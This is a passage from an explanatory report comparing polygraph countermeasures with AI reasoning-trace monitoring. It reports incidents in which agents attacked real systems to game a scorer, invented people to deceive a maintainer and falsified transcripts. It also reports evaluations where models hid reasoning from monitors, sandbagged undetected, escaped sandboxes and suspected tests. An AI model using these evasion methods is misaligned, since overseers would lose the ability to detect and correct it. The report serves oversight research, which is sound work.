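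METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions. The two accounts overlap but suggest different remedies. If the agents mainly wanted to deceive a scorer, hiding the answers better wouldn't have removed their reason to attack.

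The traces also provided evidence about what the agents knew. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The actions alone would not have shown whether the agents thought Hugging Face was a permitted target. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none did.

But METR's conclusions depend partly on AI systems that it didn't fully trust. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.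 METR couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled it.

The records are also in some doubt, because agents had falsified parts of some transcripts that METR read. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's findings unless OpenAI meant different logs.

UK AISI had less success in establishing what an agent believed when it investigated its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it.

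Staff reviewed all the runs using automated scans and expert reading, and identified 19 separate actions. They could reconstruct what the agents did, but the evidence was mixed on when the agent understood that its actions were real, so they couldn't be certain. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of a simulation, it may not have believed it was deceiving a real person.

No trace monitor discovered either incident. Hugging Face announced a break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and OpenAI's investigation began with an alert about unusual account activity. AISI noticed data leaving its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Traces were useful once investigators knew which runs to read. These cases don't show that monitors would have missed the incidents, because OpenAI's monitor wasn't running on that work and AISI had no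 monitor designed to watch the test as it ran.

### A concealed information test for AI

The concealed information test avoids vague questions by checking whether a person recognises a detail that an uninvolved person wouldn't. Investigators of AI incidents can do something similar with a text search. To find the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its transcripts for the message board's location followed by "zz", the letters agents used to begin their messages. An agent that had never found the board would have had little reason to write that combination.

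Like the polygraph version, the search detects knowledge rather than guilt. About 500 of the agents that used the board didn't join the attack, so investigators still had to read what each agent did.

The agents expected a similar test. According to METR, they thought the scorer would look for where a flag first appeared in a transcript. If it appeared before the agent had broken into the target, the agent must have got it some other way. The agents called anyone who had seen a flag too early "poisoned", and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. OpenAI wasn't running this check, but it would have been a good one. An honest agent would almost never write a flag's arbitrary characters by accident, so the false positive rate should be very low.

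Detecting knowledge that a model never states is harder. Cooney and colleagues came close to this with the model that used a feminine verb form when translating its user's sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The translation shows that the model had this information, so its denial is evidence of lying.

Unlike the concealed information test, a translation has no built-in error rate, but researchers can estimate one by giving the same sentences to the original model, from before it was trained to keep the secret. Suppose the original model chooses the feminine form 10% of the time and the trained model 60% of the time. If the choices are independent, the trained model has an 83% chance of using the feminine form in at least five of ten sentences, compared with 0.2% for the original. A polygraph examiner can't make this comparison, because nobody can go back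 and test a suspect as they were before the crime.

The test would work less well for a model that secretly believed its user was a man. French speakers often use the masculine form when they don't know someone's gender, so an honest model might do the same. A model can also keep a secret without revealing it in every task. When Cooney and colleagues tried new questions for which the user's gender was relevant, the models built on the older of their two base models used the hidden belief 60% of the time, including cases where it appeared only in the reasoning trace. The belief was useful for these questions but not necessary, so a model could give an acceptable answer without it.

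The same approach could detect a hidden ability. Another of their models deliberately did badly at maths in English but performed normally in other languages. An auditor could give it the same problems in English and French and compare the scores, because a model that was simply bad at maths should do about equally badly in both.

In each of these cases, the researchers knew the secret because they had created it. An auditor who didn't suspect that a model was hiding its user's gender would have no reason to ask for a French translation.

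## Can people beat the polygraph?

The accuracy figures for the polygraph come from people with no training in beating it. The National Research Council thought countermeasures, meaning anything an examinee does on purpose to change the result, were perhaps the most serious problem with using the polygraph in practice. In laboratory experiments, brief training has allowed about half of guilty volunteers to pass. Spies have much stronger reasons to train and may have help from an intelligence service, but no public study has tested people like that.

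### Why comparing reactions leaves an opening

Researchers divide most countermeasures into three classes. Drugs and alcohol act on the whole body, mental countermeasures rely on what the examinee thinks about, and physical ones use small hidden movements or self-inflicted discomfort.

The comparison question test depends on which questions produce the larger reactions. If a thief's reaction measures 6 units on the question about the theft and 4 on a comparison question, the examiner would count this as a sign of deception. If the thief could raise the reaction to the comparison question to 8, the examiner would count the result as a sign of honesty, even though the reaction to the theft question hadn't changed. In a concealed information test, a guilty person who recognises the true detail could try to react more strongly to the false ones. An innocent person couldn't do this because they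 don't know which detail is true.

Drugs are less suited to this purpose. A sedative that halved both of the thief's reactions would leave them at 3 and 2 units, so the question about the theft would still produce the larger reaction. Honts, Amato and Gordon point out in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test* (2001) that dampening or increasing every reaction should at worst make the result inconclusive.

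The few drug experiments, most of which used the concealed information test, gave mixed results. The National Research Council described a 1981 study in which Waid and colleagues gave a small group of students an anti-anxiety drug. The drug made the students' concealed knowledge harder to detect, and the examiner didn't notice that they had taken it. In 1992, Iacono and colleagues used the same drug at the same dose with a different mock crime and found no effect. Two other drugs made no difference either. The council thought it was too early to rule out drug effects, because researchers had tested only a few drugs, on undergraduates who had little to lose.

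### What brief training achieved

The psychologist Charles Honts, whose 2021 review defends the polygraph's accuracy, also produced most of the evidence that people can beat it. But he didn't find this at first. In his thesis, *The effects of simple physical countermeasures on the physiological detection of deception* (1982), he tested 48 students, including two guilty groups trained in a physical countermeasure, and the training didn't help them beat the test.

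Later experiments, however, found that some trained people could beat the test. Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994), in *Mental and physical countermeasures reduce the accuracy of polygraph tests*, recruited 120 people from the general community. Of the 100 who were guilty of a mock crime, 80 received training in either a mental or a physical countermeasure. The two kinds of countermeasure worked equally well, and about half of the trained people beat the test. The test caught at most the other half, and fewer if any of their results were inconclusive.

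People who improvise countermeasures do much worse. In *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988) studied 65 people in four mock-crime experiments. About 60% of the guilty participants said they had tried to influence the result without training, and none of those who tried passed. Independent evaluators reached the right verdict in 80% of cases, the wrong one in 3%, and no conclusion in 17%.

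Knowing how the polygraph works doesn't seem to be enough to beat it. Rovner (1986), in *The Accuracy of Physiological Detection of Deception for Subjects with Prior Knowledge*, found that the test was 95% accurate both for people with no information about it and for people with detailed information. Accuracy fell to 71% for people who had both information and practice. Ogilvie and Dutton (2008), in *Improving the Detection of Physical Countermeasures With Chair Sensors*, say that training works only with expert feedback during a live recording. They cite a 2007 study by Honts and Alloway in which guilty people who followed advice from the internet did not improve their scores.

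These results are reassuring about ordinary suspects, who seldom have access to a polygraph and a coach, but less so about spies, whose employers could provide both. Honts and colleagues modelled their training on what a hostile intelligence service might do, but participants had only a short session with a research assistant.

The evidence on purely mental methods is less consistent. Two studies in the National Research Council's review suggested that these methods reduce accuracy, while others found weak effects, and post-hypnotic suggestion had no effect. Honts's experiments as a whole suggested that physical methods work better than mental ones, although the 1994 experiment found no difference. Most researchers recorded only the verdicts and didn't check whether a countermeasure had changed the bodily reactions as intended, so it is hard to tell why a method worked in one experiment and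 failed in another.

### Could examiners tell?

Polygraph examiners commonly say they can spot countermeasures from a person's behaviour or from the chart. In a 2001 study, Honts and colleagues tested 192 people, half of them guilty of a mock theft, and asked them afterwards whether they had tried to influence the result. About 90% of the guilty and about half of the innocent said they had. Three instructors from the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute then rated how likely each person was to have used countermeasures.

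The ratings had no relationship with what the participants reported (an average correlation of −0.01), and the instructors agreed only weakly with one another. Together, the instructors judged 44 times that a participant had used countermeasures, when about 400 such judgements would have been correct. Twenty-one of the 44 judgements were about innocent people, and half of the participants were innocent, so choosing charts at random would have worked about as well.

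This was a hard test for the instructors because many of the attempts may have left nothing to see. Most were mental, and they had no measurable effect on the guilty participants' scores. But in the 1994 experiment, where countermeasures worked, Honts and colleagues also found them hard to detect, either by observation or with instruments.

Examiners also disagree about which charts look suspicious. Goodson, Honts and colleagues, in *Pre-test Breathing Instructions Increase Perceptions of Respiratory Countermeasures* (2014), asked 13 experienced Texas examiners to read charts from 60 people applying for police jobs. The examiners' agreement about countermeasures was 0.34 on a scale where researchers normally want at least 0.8 for important decisions. Nobody knew which applicants had used countermeasures, so the study couldn't measure accuracy.

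Half of the applicants had been told to breathe normally, an instruction some examiners use to discourage manipulation. The readers suspected countermeasures in 34% of judgements about these applicants, compared with 23% for the others. The effect was modest and needs replication, but the instruction may have made applicants' breathing look less natural.

### Why innocent people try it

Innocent people may use countermeasures because they know the polygraph makes mistakes and don't want to risk their careers on it. Others worry that nerves, or guilt about something minor, will make them fail. The National Research Council thought that using countermeasures in these cases might be misguided but was "certainly not irrational".

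Examiners have often taken a harsher view. In a 1999 court case, an Ohio State Highway Patrol sergeant testified that trying to defeat the test is "only done for one reason, and that's to cover deception". Several agencies told the National Research Council that they might treat people judged to be using countermeasures the same as people who failed.

Countermeasures can also make an innocent person's chart look worse. In the 2001 study, innocent participants who tried countermeasures averaged −3.91, while those who didn't averaged +4.55, on a scale where positive scores indicate honesty. Honts and colleagues concluded that the attempts had backfired. But the participants chose whether to try countermeasures, and people who felt anxious about the accusation may have been more likely both to try them and to react strongly to the relevant questions.

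Other studies only partly resolve this. In *Spontaneous countermeasures during polygraph examinations*, Otter-Henderson and Honts (2001) ran a mock job screening with 80 people, using the older test format that has irrelevant questions instead of comparison questions. Of the truthful participants, 30% had tried countermeasures, but this did not affect their scores. In Rovner's experiment, however, innocent people who had practised were harder to clear. Anxiety is a less likely explanation there, because the practice was part of the experiment.

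Even an examiner who could detect every countermeasure would struggle to find spies this way. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and that all 10 use countermeasures, along with 30% of the loyal employees. The examiner would flag 3,007 people, 0.3% of them spies. If only 1% of loyal employees used countermeasures, about 9% of those flagged would be spies. The true proportion of loyal employees who use countermeasures is unknown, and the National Research Council warned against assuming that people in real examinations use them as often as volunteers do.

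### The case for motion sensors

*Can you beat a polygraph*, an article on a British polygraph trade site, argues that the older experiments are less relevant because examiners now use motion sensors. The American Polygraph Association has required them since 2012, and its *APA Standards of Practice* (2023) still include a seat sensor in the minimum equipment.

Ogilvie and Dutton provide some support for this argument. Five police examiners read 68 sets of charts from a mock-crime experiment, then read them again at least two months later with an extra line from sensors that recorded movement in the chair. Without such sensors, examiners generally do no better than chance at spotting physical countermeasures. The extra line significantly improved the five examiners' performance and didn't make them more suspicious of people who hadn't been told to use countermeasures.

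But the guilty participants in this experiment had learned a movement that the sensors could pick up. Ogilvie and Dutton accept that the sensors would miss drugs, mental countermeasures and movements out of range. This gap is serious if mental methods work as well as physical ones, as they did in the 1994 experiment, because a person who expects sensors can switch to a mental one. The requirement also came before the research needed to apply it consistently. Two years after it took effect, Goodson and colleagues wrote that there were still no validated rules for interpreting the sensors.

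The British article also accurately quotes the National Research Council as saying that scientific evidence is needed to support claims that people can easily be trained to beat both the polygraph and the examiner. The committee was just as sceptical of examiners' claim to detect countermeasures, which it said would be much more credible if researchers had identified bodily signs of countermeasure use. It also knew of no study of how well countermeasures work when examiners systematically try to detect and deter them. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't favour either side.

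### Is the concealed information test safer?

The concealed information test has a stronger rationale than the comparison question test, but it is still vulnerable to countermeasures. Honts, Devitt and colleagues (1996), in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test*, tested 40 people and found that both kinds of countermeasure reduced the test's accuracy, physical ones more than mental ones.

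The effect of countermeasures depends on what the examiner measures. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* describes two experiments in which mental countermeasures made skin conductance less informative but had no effect on a measure of breathing. Elaad and Zvi (2019), in *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test*, found a similar pattern in their review of earlier work. They also noted that guilty people who used countermeasures still reacted more strongly to the true details than uninformed innocent people did.

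In the earlier studies, researchers told participants exactly when to use a countermeasure. Elaad and Zvi let 120 of their 241 students decide how often to use one. Students who rated themselves as good liars or scored higher on narcissism used it more often. The results conflicted on whether this changed their bodily reactions.

Some researchers have replaced the usual polygraph sensors with recordings of brain activity. These tests measure the P300, an electrical response that appears about 300 milliseconds after a person notices something significant. *Simple, Effective Countermeasures to P300-based Tests of Detection of Concealed Information* (Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment in which the test detected 82% of guilty participants who used no countermeasures, but only 18% of those who did. Rosenfeld and other researchers then redesigned the test. The new version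 has resisted several kinds of countermeasure, according to *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain-based feedback concealed information test* (2022). Researchers can sometimes fix a weakness once they have found it, but these results provide little evidence about countermeasures they haven't tried.

### The people nobody has tested

All the countermeasure studies the National Research Council reviewed involved mock crimes, and most used researchers or their assistants as examiners. The stakes were low; participants in the 2001 study could earn a one-dollar bonus for passing. Most of the evidence that countermeasures work came from Honts and his collaborators, so the committee wanted other laboratories to confirm it.

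These limitations could make the experiments either overstate or understate the problem. A real suspect faces a more experienced interrogator and might be too frightened to use a countermeasure well, but a spy could practise for months instead of minutes.

The National Research Council thought perhaps the most important gap in the research was the lack of studies on highly motivated, extensively trained people. It expected foreign intelligence services to look for ways to get their agents through the test, but could not tell whether training would work or how long it would take. Classified studies may exist, but nobody told the council's committee of any, even in a classified briefing for some of its members. Research on AI lie detectors has the same gap when none of the test models has learned to evade them, as in Cooney and colleagues' study.

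Training would weaken the test most if the people an agency most wants to catch were also the most likely to be trained. In the committee's example of 10 spies among 10,000 employees, the test catches eight spies at the "suspicious" threshold. If training allowed half of those eight to pass, the test would catch only four, while still flagging the same number of loyal employees as before.

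## Can capable models keep their reasoning out of the trace?

A model may struggle to hide a plan when a task is too hard to do without written working, because the plan then has to pass through the reasoning trace, where a monitor can read it. Polygraph examinees don't face this difficulty, which is the strongest reason to expect trace monitors to do better than the polygraph. How much it helps monitors depends on how much a model can do without writing, which changed sharply during 2026.

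### Why hard tasks leave a written record

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* starts its argument with the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. To produce each token, a transformer passes text through a fixed series of layers, and inside the network information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes it down and reads it again.

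Suppose the layers allow at most 100 steps in one pass through the network, where each step needs the result of the one before. A calculation with 1,000 such steps would take at least ten passes, so the model would have to carry intermediate results through the trace at least nine times. The trace serves as working memory, like the paper used for long division.

On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. The paper calls this a propensity to think out loud, as distinct from a necessity. The propensity still helps monitors catch misconduct, but it is easier to lose than the necessity. A model might lose it if a developer penalised long traces to save money, or if the model learned that someone was reading them. In 2025, the researchers couldn't say how much of the success of trace monitoring depended on each.

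Even when a model must write out its reasoning to complete a task, people may not be able to understand the text, although models learn from human writing and mostly use words as people do. The incriminating part of a plan may also be simple enough to leave unwritten. An agent that intends to steal data might need to write out a network's layout, as an honest engineer would, but not its intention to steal. And some serious harms, such as deleting a database, may take little reasoning.

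OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a direct test of the necessity argument. Researchers gave models a programming job and told them to solve an unrelated maths problem at the same time without a monitor noticing. They chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it couldn't solve them without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw the whole transcript detected the maths every time. In the same test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed almost completely at some problems it could normally solve.

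OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't conceal long reasoning inside innocent-looking text. But the monitor had an advantage because it was instructed to look for irrelevant maths. The task would be harder for a monitor looking for any kind of misconduct.

A capable model could still defeat a trace monitor by controlling what it writes in the trace or by reasoning without writing it down. It could also behave well only when it suspects a test, so that the developer never sees the behaviour the monitor is supposed to catch.

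### Controlling what the trace says

The first large study of trace control, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026), had reassuring results. It tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an existing test of science, general knowledge, tool use or programming with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word. A model's score was the share of its traces that followed the instruction.

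The scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions 2.7% of the time when they applied to its trace and 61.9% of the time when they applied to its final answer. The models seemed to understand the instructions, because they often noted in the trace that they were breaking them and then continued to do so.

Larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off. Control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The score of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, dropped by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on maths problems. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

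OpenAI concluded that trace control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time. But it said it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low, and it recommended the test as an early warning. Six months later, Astra's results were very different. The table shows how often three OpenAI models obeyed instructions about their traces in OpenAI's test and in a separate test by UK AISI.

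| Model | OpenAI's test (traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 93% |

In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked for the name of a historical official. It filled its trace with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

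OpenAI also tested evasion directly, because following an instruction about style is different from hiding a plan. In one test, it told models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the traces and was looking for this behaviour caught nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. Brief training has allowed about half of guilty volunteers to beat a polygraph test, whereas Astra needed only the instruction to avoid detection, with no training in evasion.

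In another test, researchers told Astra to attack a "honeypot", a fake system planted as bait. A monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack when the researchers hadn't mentioned monitoring. It caught substantially fewer when they told Astra about the monitor, even without asking Astra to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning then, and some of its successful attacks had no trace at all. But in the test with deliberate mistakes, just mentioning the monitor made little difference.

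Monitors that also had access to the model's actions were much harder to evade. They caught every honeypot attack, and a specialised monitor with access to everything caught nearly all sabotage in a simulation of OpenAI's systems. Deliberately wrong answers were harder to catch because they look the same as mistakes. Part of OpenAI's regular monitoring system had access to the full record of the test on dangerous subjects, but it caught almost none of either model's deliberately wrong answers, whether or not the model was trying to avoid detection.

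Most of these results measure what Astra can do when told to, which may differ from what it would do unprompted. UK AISI's December 2026 findings have the same limitation. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces, but still struggle to sustain this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

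### Do OpenAI's results conflict?

In March, reinforcement learning appeared to reduce models' control over their reasoning traces. But Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI hadn't seen in its earlier models. OpenAI's November 2026 study of monitorability across the model lifecycle found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both increase control. It also found that stronger base models, meaning models before this later training, can do more without a trace.

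The March study's measurements are compatible with the later ones. The study tested the models available at the time, and its clearest evidence about reinforcement learning came from one small model trained only on maths. That evidence didn't show that reinforcement learning would reduce control in every model. The later results do contradict the more hopeful reading of the study, that further training would tend to keep traces honest without anyone intervening.

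Trace length accounts for part of the difference between models, because long traces are harder to control and Astra's are shorter than its predecessor's. But the table above compares OpenAI's models on traces of similar length, and Astra's score is still nearly four times GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The kind of training may matter too. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist explains that modern models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI has to supervise many of these interactions, which makes it harder to separate what it trains from the reasoning it tries to leave alone. A model that learns to adapt its messages to a reader might then do the same in its trace. A small model that practises only maths problems would have little chance to learn this.

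That explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it released Astra. It was fairly confident that it hadn't put significant direct pressure on the traces by grading them, and quite confident that changes to the network's design weren't responsible for the difference. It also found that trace control had risen along with the ability to do tasks without a trace. This fits the working-memory argument, because a model that doesn't need the text for its calculations can put something else there.

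### Reasoning without writing it down

UK AISI measured what models can do without a trace by giving them maths competition problems and making them answer immediately. It rated each problem by how long a strong student would need to solve it, then found the difficulty at which each model got half the answers right. In the results published with Astra's release, that difficulty was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. 凤凰网 gives AISI's December figures as about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it.

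AISI warned that Astra's first score might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems during training. But OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more without reasoning in writing than earlier models could, including on tasks that required an immediate numerical answer.

These results raise the level of task difficulty at which the necessity argument starts to apply. If working out how to sabotage a program takes as much thought as a 15-minute maths problem, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have had to write some of that reasoning down, while Astra might not. The comparison is rough, because skill at maths competitions may not carry over to planning sabotage. AISI didn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and it made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall.

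If the trace is empty, a monitor can check only the model's actions. AISI tested this kind of monitoring by having models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

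Action monitoring isn't getting worse for every model. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. On some questions, this was because Astra disclosed more in its final answers about what had influenced them. In one of the sabotage tests, though, Astra was worse at hiding what it had done.

### How much of Astra's reasoning is written out?

Press reports in September 2026 suggested that Astra did some of its thinking in a hidden form. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), The Information had reported that a new technique improved the model's performance but might also have made its thoughts less transparent. OpenAI disputed that reporting and told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional.

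With this technique, called recurrent depth, the model processes the same text several times before writing anything. In principle, this could greatly weaken the necessity argument, because each extra round allows more steps without writing. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In the earlier example, doubling the depth would allow 200 dependent steps per pass instead of 100. A model doing a 1,000-step calculation would still have to write down intermediate results at least four times.

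According to OpenAI's system card, Astra tends to write shorter and less informative traces than GPT-5.6 Sol, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. OpenAI attributes most of the fall in Astra's monitorability scores to this. It says Astra seems to have "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning", which means that both reasons for expecting a model's plans to appear in its trace have weakened.

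When Astra did write at length, its traces were mostly about as informative as its predecessor's. The exceptions were a test of destructive actions and one in which a patient's opinion influenced the model's medical answers. In both, even Astra's longer traces tended to give what looked like an independent reason for the answer, so the monitor couldn't see what had really influenced the model.

None of these statements includes a figure for the share of Astra's reasoning that is written out. That share would be hard to calculate because there is no obvious way to measure unwritten reasoning.

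The reasoning that models do write out can also be hard to use. UK AISI found that people could generally understand Astra's traces, but the traces were more compressed than those of earlier models and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. Outside organisations often see only summaries, and up to 80% of these were missing in AISI's long simulated cyberattacks.

Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI's ability to rely on trace monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He blamed the mixing of reasoning with supervised communication, models' growing ability to manipulate their own reasoning, and how much they can now do without writing out their reasoning. He thought these problems might be solvable, but expected progress in AI to depend increasingly on whether developers can trust their monitoring.

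### Behaving differently under test

Polygraph examinees always know that they are taking a test. If an AI model can detect a test, that is a problem, because developers want to know how it behaves when nobody is testing it. AISI found that models sometimes act differently when someone is monitoring them.

In at least some tests, models now very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

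Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and finds no misconduct. If every test is a fair sample of the model's normal behaviour, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of misconduct is below about 0.3%. If only the 40 tests in which the model didn't raise the possibility of being tested are informative, the limit rises to about 7%. The 7% figure is pessimistic, because a model can consider the possibility without believing it, or suspect a test and behave as it would have anyway.

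Written signs that the model suspected a test were also more common with Astra than with earlier models. Apollo Research found them in 41.1% of Astra's test runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. When Astra reasoned for as long as it could, they appeared in 50.6% of runs. This is partly why Apollo gave little weight to Astra's low rates of misbehaviour. In one test, for example, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

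In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tried to check whether suspicion of being tested explained the difference. The reduction was about 57% when the researchers counted only tasks where neither model had written anything suggesting it suspected a test, so written suspicion doesn't account for the improvement. But this comparison would still include any tasks where a model suspected a test without saying so in writing, and Astra writes less than its predecessor. If suspicion appears less often in future models' traces, the models may suspect tests less often or may have stopped mentioning it.

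When a model's trace says it suspects a test, that suspicion may also be an excuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used simulations to recreate UK AISI's July 2026 incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The model often reasoned, with invalid arguments, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

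Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the trace describes the situation as simulated. Their results also mean that a monitor shouldn't treat such reasoning as an innocent explanation for the behaviour.

### Training monitorability back

Developers may be able to reverse some of these losses. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested a method that rewards a model when its trace reveals something about its output that the prompt alone doesn't. For each prompt, the model produces several traces, each followed by an output. The method then compares how likely an output is given its own trace with how likely it is on average across all the traces:

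reward = log P(output | prompt, own trace) − log (average of P(output | prompt, trace) over all the traces)

The researchers divide this by the length of the output. If an output has a probability of 0.8 given its own trace and 0.2 given each of three others, the average is 0.35. The reward is positive because 0.8 is higher than that average. If the output is equally likely after any of the traces, the traces provide no information about it and the reward is zero.

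The training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalises changes in which outputs follow from a given trace, so that the model can't easily develop a private code. No monitor takes part, so the training gives the model no particular monitor to learn to evade. (Using a monitor's verdict as a reward carries that risk.)

The researchers tried the method on three models whose traces had become less useful. They had trained the first, GPT-OSS-120B, to write shorter traces. On a set of science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, as rated by another language model, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% on a broader set of questions and 24% on competition maths, neither of which was used in training.

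The other two models misbehaved and concealed it. The first was a small Qwen model that had learned to pass programming tests by cheating while evading a monitor. The second was a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained on synthetic documents about hiding product defects and about a monitor that looked for such concealment. It then told customers that the products had no defects.

| | Coding model, before | Coding model, after | Customer-support model, before | Customer-support model, after |
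|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with misconduct | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of misconduct that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Uncaught misconduct per 100 responses | 85 | 17 | 34 | 2 |

The last row is the rate of misconduct multiplied by the share that the monitor missed. The figures for the customer-support model cover only conversations about defective products. For the coding model, the monitor's false positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

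Most of the coding model's improvement came from cheating less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained, so the paper's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability is generous. The method also helped with models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On one set of harmful requests, for example, it raised a monitor's balanced accuracy in predicting unsafe answers from 64% to 75%.

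A model might earn the reward just by copying its answer into the trace or by writing more. Anwar and colleagues removed the copied answers and found that the monitors did almost as well. Rewarding models for length alone improved monitoring of the compressed model but did little or nothing in the other settings.

All of these experiments used open models less capable than Astra, and mostly short tasks. The researchers say that agents' long tasks would make the method more expensive. They also don't know whether the gains would survive further training or a model that actively tried to evade monitoring. The method encourages a model to write down more of what determines its output, but doesn't make it more dependent on writing to do hard tasks. It may therefore make models more likely to think out loud even as they continue to need it less.

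Asking a model for clearer traces may not make it easier to monitor. When OpenAI prompted Astra to be less monitorable on a set of impossible programming tasks, the monitor caught a smaller share of its cheating. Prompting it to be more monitorable didn't raise that share above the normal level.

### A signal that developers can change

Polygraph researchers can improve the questions, sensors and scoring, but they can't change how the human body responds to lying. The body also changes so slowly that a skin conductance experiment from the 1980s is still relevant. By contrast, OpenAI's March 2026 figures for trace control no longer described its newest model by September.

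Developers' decisions affect how much a trace reveals, sometimes as a side effect of saving money. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, its average rating on science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Other decisions help keep traces informative. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* suggests that a developer could also return to an earlier version of a model if its traces become less informative during training.

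Drawing partly on interviews with 25 experts, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) identified more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. It warned that developers could miss some of these losses because they don't routinely measure many of the properties involved. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will replace those that reason in text. If that happens, developers will lose one of their best sources of evidence.

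Some of the loss in monitorability may come with greater capability. OpenAI says it didn't set out to make Astra write less, and its November study found that stronger base models can do more without a trace. If that continues, developers who want to keep relying on traces may have to hold back better-performing models. OpenAI has said it won't accept further losses in monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It didn't specify the limit when it released Astra.

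## What do false alarms cost?

How low an agency or developer should set its decision threshold depends partly on the consequences of each false alarm and who bears them.

### Careers, morale and recruitment

When an employee fails a security polygraph, the agency can investigate or act on the result alone. Investigations are slow and expensive, and the National Research Council expected nearly all of them to be of innocent people. Acting on the result alone would stall or end the careers of loyal staff, some with skills the agency can't easily replace. Employees who pass may also work less well if they know a routine test could put them under suspicion, and some specialists may never apply.

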